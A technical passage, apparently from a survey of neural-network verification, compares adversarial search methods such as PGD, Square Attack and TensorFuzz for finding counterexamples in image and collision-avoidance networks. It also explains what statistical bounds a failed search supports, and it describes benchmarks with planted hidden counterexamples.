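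The results were very different on images:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | BIM | PGD | TensorFuzz | All verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DAVE | 30,000 | 100 | 74 | 73 | 0 | 33 |
| DroNet | 40,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | fewer than 10 | 0 |

The DAVE networks steer a car from a camera image. Each property requires the steering output to stay within a given range when every pixel of one image can change by a limited amount. FGSM found 69 violations with a single gradient step, so most of these problems were easy for a gradient-based search. The falsifiers together found 82, eight more than BIM alone. PGD found no more violations than BIM, even with random restarts.

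Half of the DAVE problems use a network with 10,277 neurons, and the other half use one with 82,669. The verifiers found 33 violations, all on the smaller network. DeepFool found 44 on the smaller network and none on the larger one. Shriver and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's default settings caused it to find none on the larger network.

A fifth benchmark, CIFAR-EQ, has 291 problems about whether two image classifiers give equivalent outputs. PGD found the most violations, which Shriver and colleagues think was largely due to its random starts. But BIM, DeepFool and the random fuzzer TensorFuzz each found at least one violation that no other method did, so random fuzzing can still contribute on images with 3,072 input values.

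The median time to find a violation, over all benchmarks and falsifiers, was 16 seconds. On DAVE it rose only from 20.2 seconds on the smaller network to 20.7 on the larger one, which has eight times as many neurons. Starting the software and converting the property probably took most of that time, so the counts are a better guide than the times to how well each search works. Shriver and colleagues published the benchmarks and scripts, so anyone could add FFN to the comparison.

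### How TensorFuzz chooses inputs

Fuzzing is an old method of testing ordinary software by feeding it random variations of valid inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a variation if it makes the program do something new, such as run a line of code that no earlier input reached. A neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, so Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, measured newness by the values of its neurons instead. Their tool works as follows:

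1. Start with a collection of one or more valid inputs.
2. Pick an input from the collection, favouring those added recently.
3. Add random noise to it, and move any value that leaves its permitted range back to the limit.
4. Run the network. If the result meets the user's definition of an error, report the input.
5. Find the stored input whose neuron values are most similar. If the distance is greater than a set amount L, add the new input to the collection.

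In step 5, the tool can compare only the output scores or only the layer before them. Odena and Goodfellow found that either choice often works well.

TensorFuzz's search is undirected, unlike FFN's, because step 4 gives only a yes or a no. For example, input B in the earlier table for property 2 misses a violation by 2 points, because weak left scores 42 and clear of conflict scores 40. A variation that lowers weak left to 41 halves that gap. A search on the satisfaction function would keep this variation and continue from it, but TensorFuzz with L = 5 would discard it because the scores have moved by only 1. TensorFuzz would instead keep an input with completely different scores, even one much further from a violation.

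Coverage does help in some cases. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula, then looked for inputs that made it return "not a number", the marker for an invalid result. Their coverage-guided tool, TensorFuzz, found such an input in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Gradients are hard to use for this problem because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being invalid.

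TensorFuzz also compared a 32-bit classifier with a 16-bit copy. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz found disagreements near about 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of variations found no new disagreements.

### Why 784 inputs were easy and 30,000 were not

TensorFuzz solved every MNIST problem, although 784 inputs is far too many to cover evenly. It could do so because of the properties it was tested on. Each property applies to every possible image, including pure noise, and compares the network's scores for three digits, a, b and c. It holds only if the scores for a and b are closer to each other than either is to the score for c. If each of the three pairs were equally likely to be the closest, two thirds of all images would violate the property. The real share depends on the network, but a large share would make violations easy to find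 with any number of inputs.

The number of inputs matters when a violation places a condition on each of them. Suppose the counterexamples cover a fixed fraction w of every input's range. The violating share is then p = wⁿ:

| w | 5 inputs | 784 inputs | 30,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 1 in 10³⁶ | 1 in 10¹³⁷³ |
| 0.99 | 95% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 10¹³¹ |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 46% | 1 in 10¹³ |

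With 30,000 inputs, uniform sampling is hopeless even if the counterexamples cover 99.9% of every range.

A second calculation is closer to the DAVE problems. Suppose the output is linear in the pixels, all the slopes have the same size, and each pixel can move up or down by the same amount. Let R be the rise in the output when every pixel moves in the direction that increases it, and suppose a violation needs a rise of R/10. One signed gradient step produces a rise of R, ten times what a violation needs.

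In a uniform random draw, most of the rises and falls cancel out, so the typical change in the output is only R/√(3n) for n inputs. With 5 inputs this is about R/4, and roughly 35% of draws are counterexamples. With 784 inputs it is about R/48, and one draw in 1.6 million is a counterexample. With 30,000 inputs it is R/300, so a violation needs 30 times the typical change, and the probability that a draw is a counterexample is below one in 10¹⁹⁰.

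This would explain why FGSM found 69 violations on DAVE while TensorFuzz found none. TensorFuzz has a slight advantage over uniform sampling because it can build on its earlier variations, but it doesn't favor those that raised the output.

### How many queries a directed search needs

A search guided by the objective can make progress without hitting the violating region by luck, but the number of queries it needs can still grow with the number of inputs.

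With FFN's settings, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of inputs. FFN takes 30 samples per input in each round, which comes to 150 queries for ACAS Xu's 5 inputs and 900,000 for DAVE's 30,000. Each round narrows the range of only one input, so narrowing every range once takes at least 750 queries for ACAS Xu and 27 billion for DAVE. FFN would need different settings to be used on images.

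Other methods need fewer queries. One uses two queries to measure the slope along a random direction, then takes a step that way. If the objective is smooth and the step has the right length, the improvement is proportional to the square of that slope. With n inputs, the squared slope along a random direction averages 1/n of the squared length of the gradient. The search therefore needs about n times as many steps as one that follows the gradient, or about 5 times as many for ACAS Xu and 30,000 times for DAVE. A step along the gradient takes about as much computation as two queries, so the same factor applies to computation.

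Nesterov and Spokoiny, and later Duchi and colleagues, analysed searches of this kind on convex objectives, which have a single valley, and a factor of about n in the number of steps appears there too. Neural networks aren't convex. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proved a bound for non-convex objectives. They analysed random search, which makes a random change to the input and keeps it if the objective improves. With the best step size, their bound on the number of steps works out as

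T = 16·n²·Δ·L / (k·τ²).

Here k is the number of inputs that each step changes, Δ is how far the objective can fall, L limits how fast its slope can change, and τ is how flat the final point has to be. The bound grows in proportion to n if every step changes all the inputs (k = n), but it grows with n² if every step changes a patch of fixed size, because the gradient may be concentrated on a few inputs that most patches miss.

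The proof assumes that inputs are unbounded and that the objective is smooth, which excludes ReLU. It guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the objective is nearly flat, and that point may be safe. Its figures are for the worst case, and random search on real image classifiers has needed far fewer than n queries.

### Estimating slopes on images

Early gradient-free attacks on image classifiers tried to reconstruct the gradient from queries. *ZOO* (2017) used finite differences, which take two queries for each pixel value. The Inception v3 classifier takes 268,203 pixel values, so a full gradient would need 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore estimated the slopes for only 128 randomly chosen pixel values at a time, and changed those values before choosing the next 128.

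The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses real gradients, was the benchmark to match. Both attacks looked for small changes that would lead to any wrong class:

| Images | Inputs | ZOO success | ZOO time | Carlini–Wagner success | Carlini–Wagner time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 100% | 1.38 min | 100% | 0.48 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100% | 3.43 min | 100% | 0.20 min |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 88.9% | up to 20 min | 100% | – |

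ZOO was about 3 times slower than the gradient-based attack on MNIST and 17 times slower on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it used up to 384,000 queries per image, and its successful changes to the images were about three times as large as those of the gradient-based attack.

NES (natural evolution strategies) estimates the gradient by adding patterns of random noise to the whole image, measuring how the objective responds to each, and averaging the patterns, weighted by the responses. A few dozen patterns give a rough estimate, so the attack can take a step much sooner than if it measured every pixel. The estimate is noisy because each random direction has only a small component along the gradient when n is large. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe such attacks as potentially successful but needing many queries, especially on images.

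### DeepSearch: test the limits of each pixel

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) uses much larger changes than ZOO. It tests each pixel separately at its lowest and highest permitted values and records which gives the better objective. It then moves all the pixels to their better limits at once. If the result isn't a counterexample, it repeats the process from there.

In the two-input example, where the output is x₁ + 2·x₂ and a counterexample must reach 15, the attack starts at (4, 2). Setting x₁ to its limits, 4 and 6, gives outputs of 8 and 10. Setting x₂ to its limits, 1 and 5, from the same starting point gives 6 and 14. The upper limit gives the larger output for both inputs, so the attack moves to (6, 5), where the output is 16. The attack finds this counterexample in five queries, while uniform sampling needs 32 on average.

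This method takes FGSM's signed step without computing the derivative, and it has the same weakness. In the modified example with a ridge at x₂ = 4.7, it also moves to (6, 5), where the output is now 13, and stays there in further rounds. Zhang and colleagues argue that when each pixel can change only slightly, the network is close enough to linear for the method to work. That argument is weaker for safety properties with wide input boxes.

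Testing each of the 30,000 pixel values in a DAVE image at both limits would take 60,000 queries. DeepSearch reduces this number by changing groups of neighbouring pixels together and splitting the groups later. Grouping pixels into 10 by 10 blocks, for example, would leave 300 values to choose instead of 30,000. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSearch was more effective than four leading attacks of the time that also used only the network's scores.

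### Square Attack: random search with patches

Square Attack makes no attempt to estimate slopes. Every pixel value may change by at most ε, and the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Inside it, set the shift of each colour to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Run the network. Keep the change if it reduces the margin between the correct class and the best wrong class, and undo it otherwise.
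4. Repeat from step 2 with squares that gradually get smaller, until a wrong class wins or the queries run out.

On an image 299 pixels wide, the first squares are 67 pixels wide and the last are 4 pixels wide. Each step takes one query.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a limit of 10,000 queries. These are the results on Inception v3, with query counts for successful attacks only:

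| Attack | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

Bandits estimates the gradient from noise with fewer dimensions than the image. Square Attack succeeded with an average of 197 queries on a network with 268,203 inputs, where ZOO would have needed 536,406 queries to estimate one gradient. The tasks differed, because ZOO also tried to keep the change to the image small. On another classifier, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so its starting pattern of random stripes was enough to fool the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

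The shape of the changes strongly affected the number of queries needed. On ResNet-50, a search that changed pixels at scattered positions, each with its own random sign, needed 401 queries on average. Using the same sign for all changes within a colour channel reduced the average to 339. Also arranging the same number of pixels in a square reduced it to 73.

Image classifiers of this type apply small square filters to the picture, which explains the effect of the patches. A filter responds most strongly when all the pixels it covers change together. If the filter is 3 by 3 pixels and the attack may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, while scattered pixels usually contain none.

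### Searching fewer directions

Successful gradient-free attacks on large images change pixel values together instead of treating hundreds of thousands of them as separate unknowns. Square Attack and DeepSearch change pixels in blocks. ZOO searched for a change of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image, which reduced the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072.

An attack can also restrict the values it tries. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) explains that the Parsimonious attack tries only the limits of the permitted change, because attacks mostly succeed there. This still leaves a choice between the two limits for each pixel value, so the attack also groups pixels into blocks.

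SimBA-DCT builds its changes from smooth waves across the image instead of blocks. Any image is a sum of waves, and the slow ones, called low frequencies, make up its broad light and dark areas. Searching only these leaves far fewer unknowns. SimBA-DCT tests one wave at a time, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that it can't correct a poor choice later. When the limit was on the total size of the change instead of the change per pixel, SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images against Inception v3, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack.

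Searching a smaller space can exclude every counterexample, as a bad cut can in FFN. ZOO's 32 by 32 search found no counterexample for an image of a bagel. A second attack on the same image had the harder goal of making the network label it "grand piano". It increased the resolution in stages to 128 by 128 and succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual increase, the attack did not succeed within its limit of 20,000 iterations.

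All of these shortcuts depend on neighbouring pixels having similar effects. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network (a distance, two angles and two speeds) are not arranged this way, and neither are the columns of most data tables. The low query counts on images are therefore weak evidence of how many queries a network with thousands of unrelated inputs would need.

Transfer instead takes the directions from a substitute network, as FLEXIFAL does with its trained copy of a system. In ZOO's experiments on CIFAR-10, FGSM on a substitute succeeded on 76.1% of images, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes, succeeded on only 25.3%. Training the substitute took nearly eight minutes. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that published query counts usually leave out this training, which takes particularly long for ImageNet. A falsifier that has the network's file can compute the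 real gradient, so it doesn't need a substitute.

### Square Attack beside PGD

Square Attack failed on only 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50, so a gradient-based attack could hardly have succeeded more often. Networks trained to resist attacks are a harder test. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The four networks use two defences, clean logit pairing (CLP) and logit squeezing (LSQ).

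| Network | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| LSQ, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| LSQ, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

PGD had 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, and Square Attack had 20,000 queries. Even with only one gradient step per run, PGD on MNIST would have taken as much computation as Square Attack's 20,000 queries, so sampling got similar results there with less computation. On CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many inputs, PGD with restarts was stronger on both networks.

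Single runs of PGD do badly on these networks partly because of gradient masking, so the comparison favours sampling. The networks that Madry and colleagues trained on MNIST are a fairer test because many researchers had already attacked them with no limit on computation. The best gradient-based attack reduced robust accuracy to 88.13%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. On TRADES, another well-studied MNIST network, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 92.58%, beating the previous record of 93.33%. It therefore matched the best gradient-based attacks, but used up to a million queries per image.

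Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, in Croce and Hein's tests of AutoAttack, Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks on all nine MNIST networks. These networks all have 784 inputs, so the result doesn't show that random search performs as well as gradient-based attacks on larger images when a network has some resistance to attack.

*RobustBlack* (2024) notes that random search may be inefficient when the attack must produce one particular wrong class, and that gradient-guided methods may do better there. Many safety properties are likewise violated only by specific outputs. A violation on DroNet, for example, requires both a large steering angle and a collision probability within a certain range.

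### Attacks since 2024

Recent attacks mostly refine the search and no longer try to reconstruct the gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this shift and gives Square Attack as an example of strong query efficiency. *Superpixel Attack* replaces Square Attack's fixed squares with areas that follow the content of the image. BruSLe (2024) is designed for attacks that may change only a few pixels. It uses a statistical model to learn which pixels are worth changing, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls it the state of the art for that problem.

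*Random Logit Scaling* reports that the best attacks using a network's scores need only dozens of queries per success, compared with thousands for attacks using only the predicted class. Square Attack's medians of 1 to 24 queries and averages of 31 to 197 on the three ImageNet classifiers are consistent with the figure for score-based attacks. A falsifier normally has access to all the outputs, so it belongs in the group that needs fewer queries.

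*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that one iteration of an attack may use several queries, so iteration counts can't be read directly as query counts. ZOO's 1,500 iterations on ImageNet took 384,000 queries, while 1,500 iterations of Square Attack take about 1,500 queries.

A 20-step PGD run takes as much computation as 40 queries. On Inception v3, Square Attack needs a median of 24 queries, which is less than one such run, and an average of 197, which is about five runs. PGD probably still needs less computation, because it often succeeds before its last step on networks without defences. But the gap is far smaller than the factor of n in the theory, which would be in the hundreds of thousands.

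### From queries to running time

*ZOO* reports that one query to Inception v3 took tens of milliseconds on a graphics processor in 2017. At 20 milliseconds each, Square Attack's 197 queries take about 4 seconds, while 20 steps of PGD take about 0.8 seconds. Computing a full gradient by finite differences would take three hours, one query at a time. ZOO ran about 320 queries a second in batches, and at that rate the gradient would take 28 minutes.

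Batching can't speed up Square Attack or PGD in the same way on a single image, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Both can still run on many images or restarts at once, and a current tool can check a whole benchmark this way.

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) presents a fuzzer that combines gradient steps with random changes. The paper tests it on six image classifiers that take 2,700 to 12,288 input values, using more than 400 properties, mostly from the verification competition. For each batch, the fuzzer uses either gradient steps (50% of the time), random noise (30%) or random moves towards the limits of the allowed input ranges (20%). It bases the size of the changes on the width of each input value's range. It keeps a test input that violates the property or activates a neuron that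 no earlier one activated, and it gives violations ten times as much weight when choosing which test inputs to vary next.

On CIFAR-100, the fuzzer tested 524 inputs a second, compared with 15 for a version that handled one input at a time. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 431 and 11. The fuzzer found its first violation within 1.2 seconds on every benchmark, but this is the time until any one of up to 199 properties failed, so it only measures the property that was easiest to violate. The fuzzer also counts multiple violations of the same property. It reported about 75,000 violations on traffic signs, where there were fewer than 50 properties, so we can't tell from this total how many properties it refuted.

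The slower version took just over 60 seconds to report its first violation on each of the three benchmarks. Zhang and Sui attribute this to its lower speed, but on traffic signs it tested about 4,800 inputs in that time, while the batch version needed only about 25 to find a violation, so speed can't be the whole explanation. Each run of the slower version lasted 60 seconds, so the program may have recorded violations only when a run ended. The increase in inputs per second is therefore more reliable evidence of batching's benefit than the time to the first violation. The fuzzer mixes gradient steps with random changes in every test, so its results don't show which of the two found the violations.

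## What a search that finds nothing shows

A failed search never proves that a property holds, but it can put an upper limit on how common counterexamples are. The tightness of that limit depends on how the inputs were chosen, and uniform sampling gives the clearest result.

### The limit from uniform sampling

Suppose counterexamples fill a share p of the region, and a program draws N inputs independently and uniformly. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so all N miss with probability

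(1 − p)ᴺ.

The larger p is, the less likely this becomes. By the usual standard, N misses in a row rule out any p that would make them less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/N.

If 150 draws all miss, p is therefore below 2% with 95% confidence. At FFN's speed, 270,000 draws take about a minute, and if they all miss, p is below about 1 in 90,000 with the same confidence.

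The 95% describes the method's error rate, not the chance that a particular network is safe. If 100 properties each had a violating share of exactly 2%, 150 draws per property would find no counterexample for about five of them.

Halving the limit takes twice as many draws. Lowering it to one in a billion requires 3 billion draws, which would take nearly eight days at FFN's speed or about four hours at 200,000 queries a second.

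### Why FFN can't claim 1 in 90,000

The formula requires every draw to come from the whole region D. FFN's first round meets this requirement, but its later rounds sample from a shrinking box. A bad cut may leave no counterexamples in that box, so failing to find one there is not evidence about the rest of D.

Only the first round after each start therefore counts toward the limit on p. At 150 samples per round, 270,000 samples make 1,800 rounds. If FFN restarts after about 50 rounds, as the pseudocode's rate of shrinking suggests, it makes 36 starts and draws 5,400 samples from the whole region. The limit on p is then about 1 in 1,800, which is 50 times weaker than the limit from uniform sampling. If FFN stops when its box first becomes tiny instead of restarting, only 150 samples count and the limit is 2%.

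The fix suggested earlier, which draws one in every 20 later samples from the whole of D, would add about 13,000 uniform draws and tighten the limit to about 1 in 6,000.

A search can also safely skip part of the region if it first proves that the part contains no counterexamples. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes a method like this. It uses abstract interpretation, which tracks ranges of values through the network, to find an area that contains every violating input and probably some safe ones. It then estimates the probability of a violation with importance sampling, which draws more samples from that area and corrects the estimate for the extra sampling. If that area were a thousandth of D, 270,000 uniform draws from it without a counterexample would put p below about 1 in 90 million.

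### What a failed gradient-based attack shows

PGD draws its random starting points uniformly from D, but the inputs it reaches by following the gradient aren't uniformly distributed. Let b be the share of starting points from which PGD reaches a counterexample. If R independent runs all fail, the same calculation puts b below about 3/R. Any stronger conclusion about the counterexamples themselves requires an assumption about how b relates to p.

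On Duong and colleagues' small network, with the limit at −0.51, b was 1/4 although p was only 1/120,000. If a user somehow knew that b is at least 1/4 whenever a counterexample exists, 11 failed runs would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the property holds. But b can be as small as p, as it is on the network with a single step, where PGD never moves and each run is one uniform draw. Without an assumption about b, 11 failed runs show only that p is below about 24%.

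The computation needed for 270,000 queries is enough for 6,750 PGD runs of 20 steps each. If every run fails, p is below about 1 in 2,250. Uniform sampling with the same computation would give a limit 40 times tighter, even if PGD were more likely to find a counterexample.

Past results can supply an assumption about how often PGD misses. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then a quick proof attempt that can't produce counterexamples. Every counterexample it reports therefore comes from PGD. The results from Ladner and colleagues allow a comparison with the most successful tool on each benchmark:

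| Benchmark | Problems | Counterexamples, best tool | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 47 | 38 |
| CORA (images) | 180 | 127 | 126 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 200 | 33 | 33 |

PGD found no counterexamples on 148 ACAS Xu problems, but nine of those (6%) have them. On the two image benchmarks, it missed almost none of the known counterexamples, although some problems remain unsettled. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence that a property holds on some kinds of problem than on others, and these rates may not apply to a different network or a weaker version of PGD.

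SobolBox reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, 115 of them were correct and none was wrong. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox got two of the 21 problems wrong. It found 10 counterexamples where the best tools found 12, so it probably reported two violated properties as safe.

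### Inputs chosen by an adversary and inputs that arise by chance

An adversary needs only one counterexample and doesn't have to find it by random sampling. In the earlier calculation for a network that takes 30,000 pixel values as input, fewer than one random image in 10¹⁹⁰ was a counterexample, but a single signed gradient step reached one. Random camera noise would almost certainly never produce that image, but someone who has the network's file and can alter its input could compute it in a moment.

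Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, accept that the share of inputs that violate the property may be the wrong measure against an effective adversary, and that the distance from a normal input to the nearest counterexample may matter more. They argue that the share is more useful when inputs arise by chance, because most applications can tolerate some risk and a large network probably has some counterexamples. Mangal and colleagues likewise argue that worst-case robustness is too strong a requirement for practical networks. They would require correct behaviour with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the user accepts.

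Whether a given violating share is tolerable depends on how often the network runs and how much harm a violation does. A network that makes one decision a second on random inputs from D would violate the property about once every 25 hours if the violating share were 1 in 90,000, and about once every 32,000 years if it were one in a trillion.

These figures assume that real inputs are spread evenly over D, which they rarely are. Suppose one corner makes up 1/9,000 of D and counterexamples fill a tenth of that corner, or 1/90,000 of D. If 1% of real inputs fall in that corner, spread evenly within it, then 1 in 1,000 real inputs will violate the property. Webb and colleagues therefore let the user specify a probability distribution for the inputs, with the uniform distribution as one option.

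### Multilevel splitting

Uniform sampling is a slow way to measure a very small p. Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, breaks the small probability into a product of larger ones. It uses a score that is 0 or more when the input violates the property, like the satisfaction function with its sign reversed. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
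2. Set a level that the best 10% of the inputs reach.
3. Discard the other inputs, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, undoing any step that takes it below the level or out of the region.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time. When the level would pass 0, set it to 0 and record the fraction of inputs that reach it.
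6. Multiply the fractions from all the levels to get an estimate of p.

(Step 4 is this simple when the distribution is uniform. Other distributions need an extra rule for accepting steps.)

In the two-input example, a violation needs an output of at least 15. The top 10% of outputs are about 14.2 or more, and 31.25% of those reach 15. The estimated share of inputs that cause a violation is therefore 0.1 × 0.3125, or 1/32, which is correct.

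If one input in a trillion violates the property, splitting needs 12 levels of 10% each. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 random steps per level, so 12 levels take about 120 million queries. Uniform sampling would need a trillion draws on average to find one counterexample. Splitting loses this advantage when counterexamples are more common. At one in a million, uniform sampling needs a million draws on average, while splitting with these settings uses about 60 million queries.

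When a property holds, the level never reaches 0 and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running product falls below a chosen threshold, P_min, and report the share as 0.

The method was tested on a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already settled all 500 properties, of which 172 have counterexamples. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, while ten billion uniform draws per property found none for eight of them. Uniform sampling thus found nothing on 336 properties, eight of which were false. This is consistent with the 3/N limit, which would put p for those eight below about one in 3 billion.

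A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and the uniform draws took about 3 minutes. The uniform sampler therefore made about 56 million queries per second on this small network, over 12,000 times FFN's rate on ACAS Xu.

Webb and colleagues also used splitting on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while 5 million uniform draws took about an hour.

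An estimate of 0 from splitting is weaker evidence than a small P_min suggests. Suppose the score has a broad hill that peaks at −0.1 and, far from it, a narrow spike that rises above 0 and fills a millionth of the region. The 10,000 starting inputs will almost certainly miss the spike. The survivors climb the hill, and their small steps can't cross the low scores between the hill and the spike. The levels approach −0.1, the running product keeps falling, and the method returns 0 however small P_min is. Three million uniform draws would have found the spike with 95% probability.

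Counterexamples can also be isolated points, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark. Their share of the inputs is then exactly 0, so even a perfect estimate of p would not show that the property is false.

More recent tools use conformal prediction, which uses a set of random samples to make a statement about the next one. If a program runs a network on 999 random inputs, the chance that one more input drawn in the same way gives a higher output than all of them is at most 1 in 1,000. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV and its Python successor n2v both offer methods based on this idea, and NNV's developers say theirs scales better to large networks and inputs. Like the 3/N limit, the guarantee is probabilistic and doesn't cover inputs that an adversary chooses.

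### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

Errors in a verifier can also go unnoticed when searches find no counterexample. In the 2023 competition, no tool found a counterexample on the vision-transformer benchmark, and the verifier Marabou reported every property as proved. Those results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to expose such errors, using networks trained to have counterexamples that are known but hard to find.

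They used small networks with 10 to 75 inputs, and built each one as follows:

1. Choose 20 random inputs, give each a random class, and put a box around it. The property is that the network assigns this class to every input in the box.
2. In 10 of the boxes, pick a point very close to a corner and give it the wrong class. This is the planted counterexample.
3. Train the network to misclassify the planted points, but only narrowly. The training stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
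4. During training, attack all 20 boxes with PGD and teach the network to classify the inputs it finds correctly.
5. After training, attack the boxes with AutoAttack and a stronger PGD that uses 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps. Discard a planted counterexample if either attack finds any counterexample in its box.

Step 4 had to include attack results from many earlier rounds, because a network trained only on the latest results became vulnerable to earlier attacks again. In tests on four settings, training on the latest results alone produced no hidden counterexamples, while training on results from the last 300 rounds produced an average of between 5.8 and 10 per network.

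The current version has 26 networks, including some with sigmoid and tanh activations. The final attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, although PGD alone used about as much computation as 10 million queries on each box. The attacks miss all 206 by design, so this result doesn't measure how often they miss counterexamples in ordinary networks, but it does show that a property can be false even when a long attack finds no counterexample.

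Zhou and colleagues examined two of the networks to see why the counterexamples are hard to find. Changing each input by an average of at most 0.00026 on one network, or 0.00073 on the other, was enough to restore the correct class. The first network has 25 inputs and input boxes 1 wide in each dimension, so a cube extending 0.00026 in each direction fills about one part in 10⁸² of the box. The violating region may be larger than this cube, but uniform sampling would be very unlikely to hit a region close to that size.

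They then gave four verifiers 100 seconds per property. The verifiers usually returned neither a counterexample nor a proof. None found a counterexample in any of the 72 boxes from the tanh networks, the vision transformers and the networks with two convolutional layers. The best result for any type of network was on the sigmoid networks, where α,β-CROWN found 4 of 11 counterexamples.

Some verifiers also reported proofs of false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for 10 of the 206 when they split cases by neuron state, and the 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29. The first two share a library that mishandled a type of averaging layer, and its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors on the networks they could run.

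The competition uses its own edition of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so developers knew that any claimed proof was probably an error. The 2026 edition has 60 properties on two networks, and only some of the properties have planted counterexamples.

A verifier that passes this test may still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced a bug into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made their computed ranges too narrow. On the four networks tested, the bug had to narrow the ranges by at least 26%, and in one case by 50%, before either tool produced a false proof.
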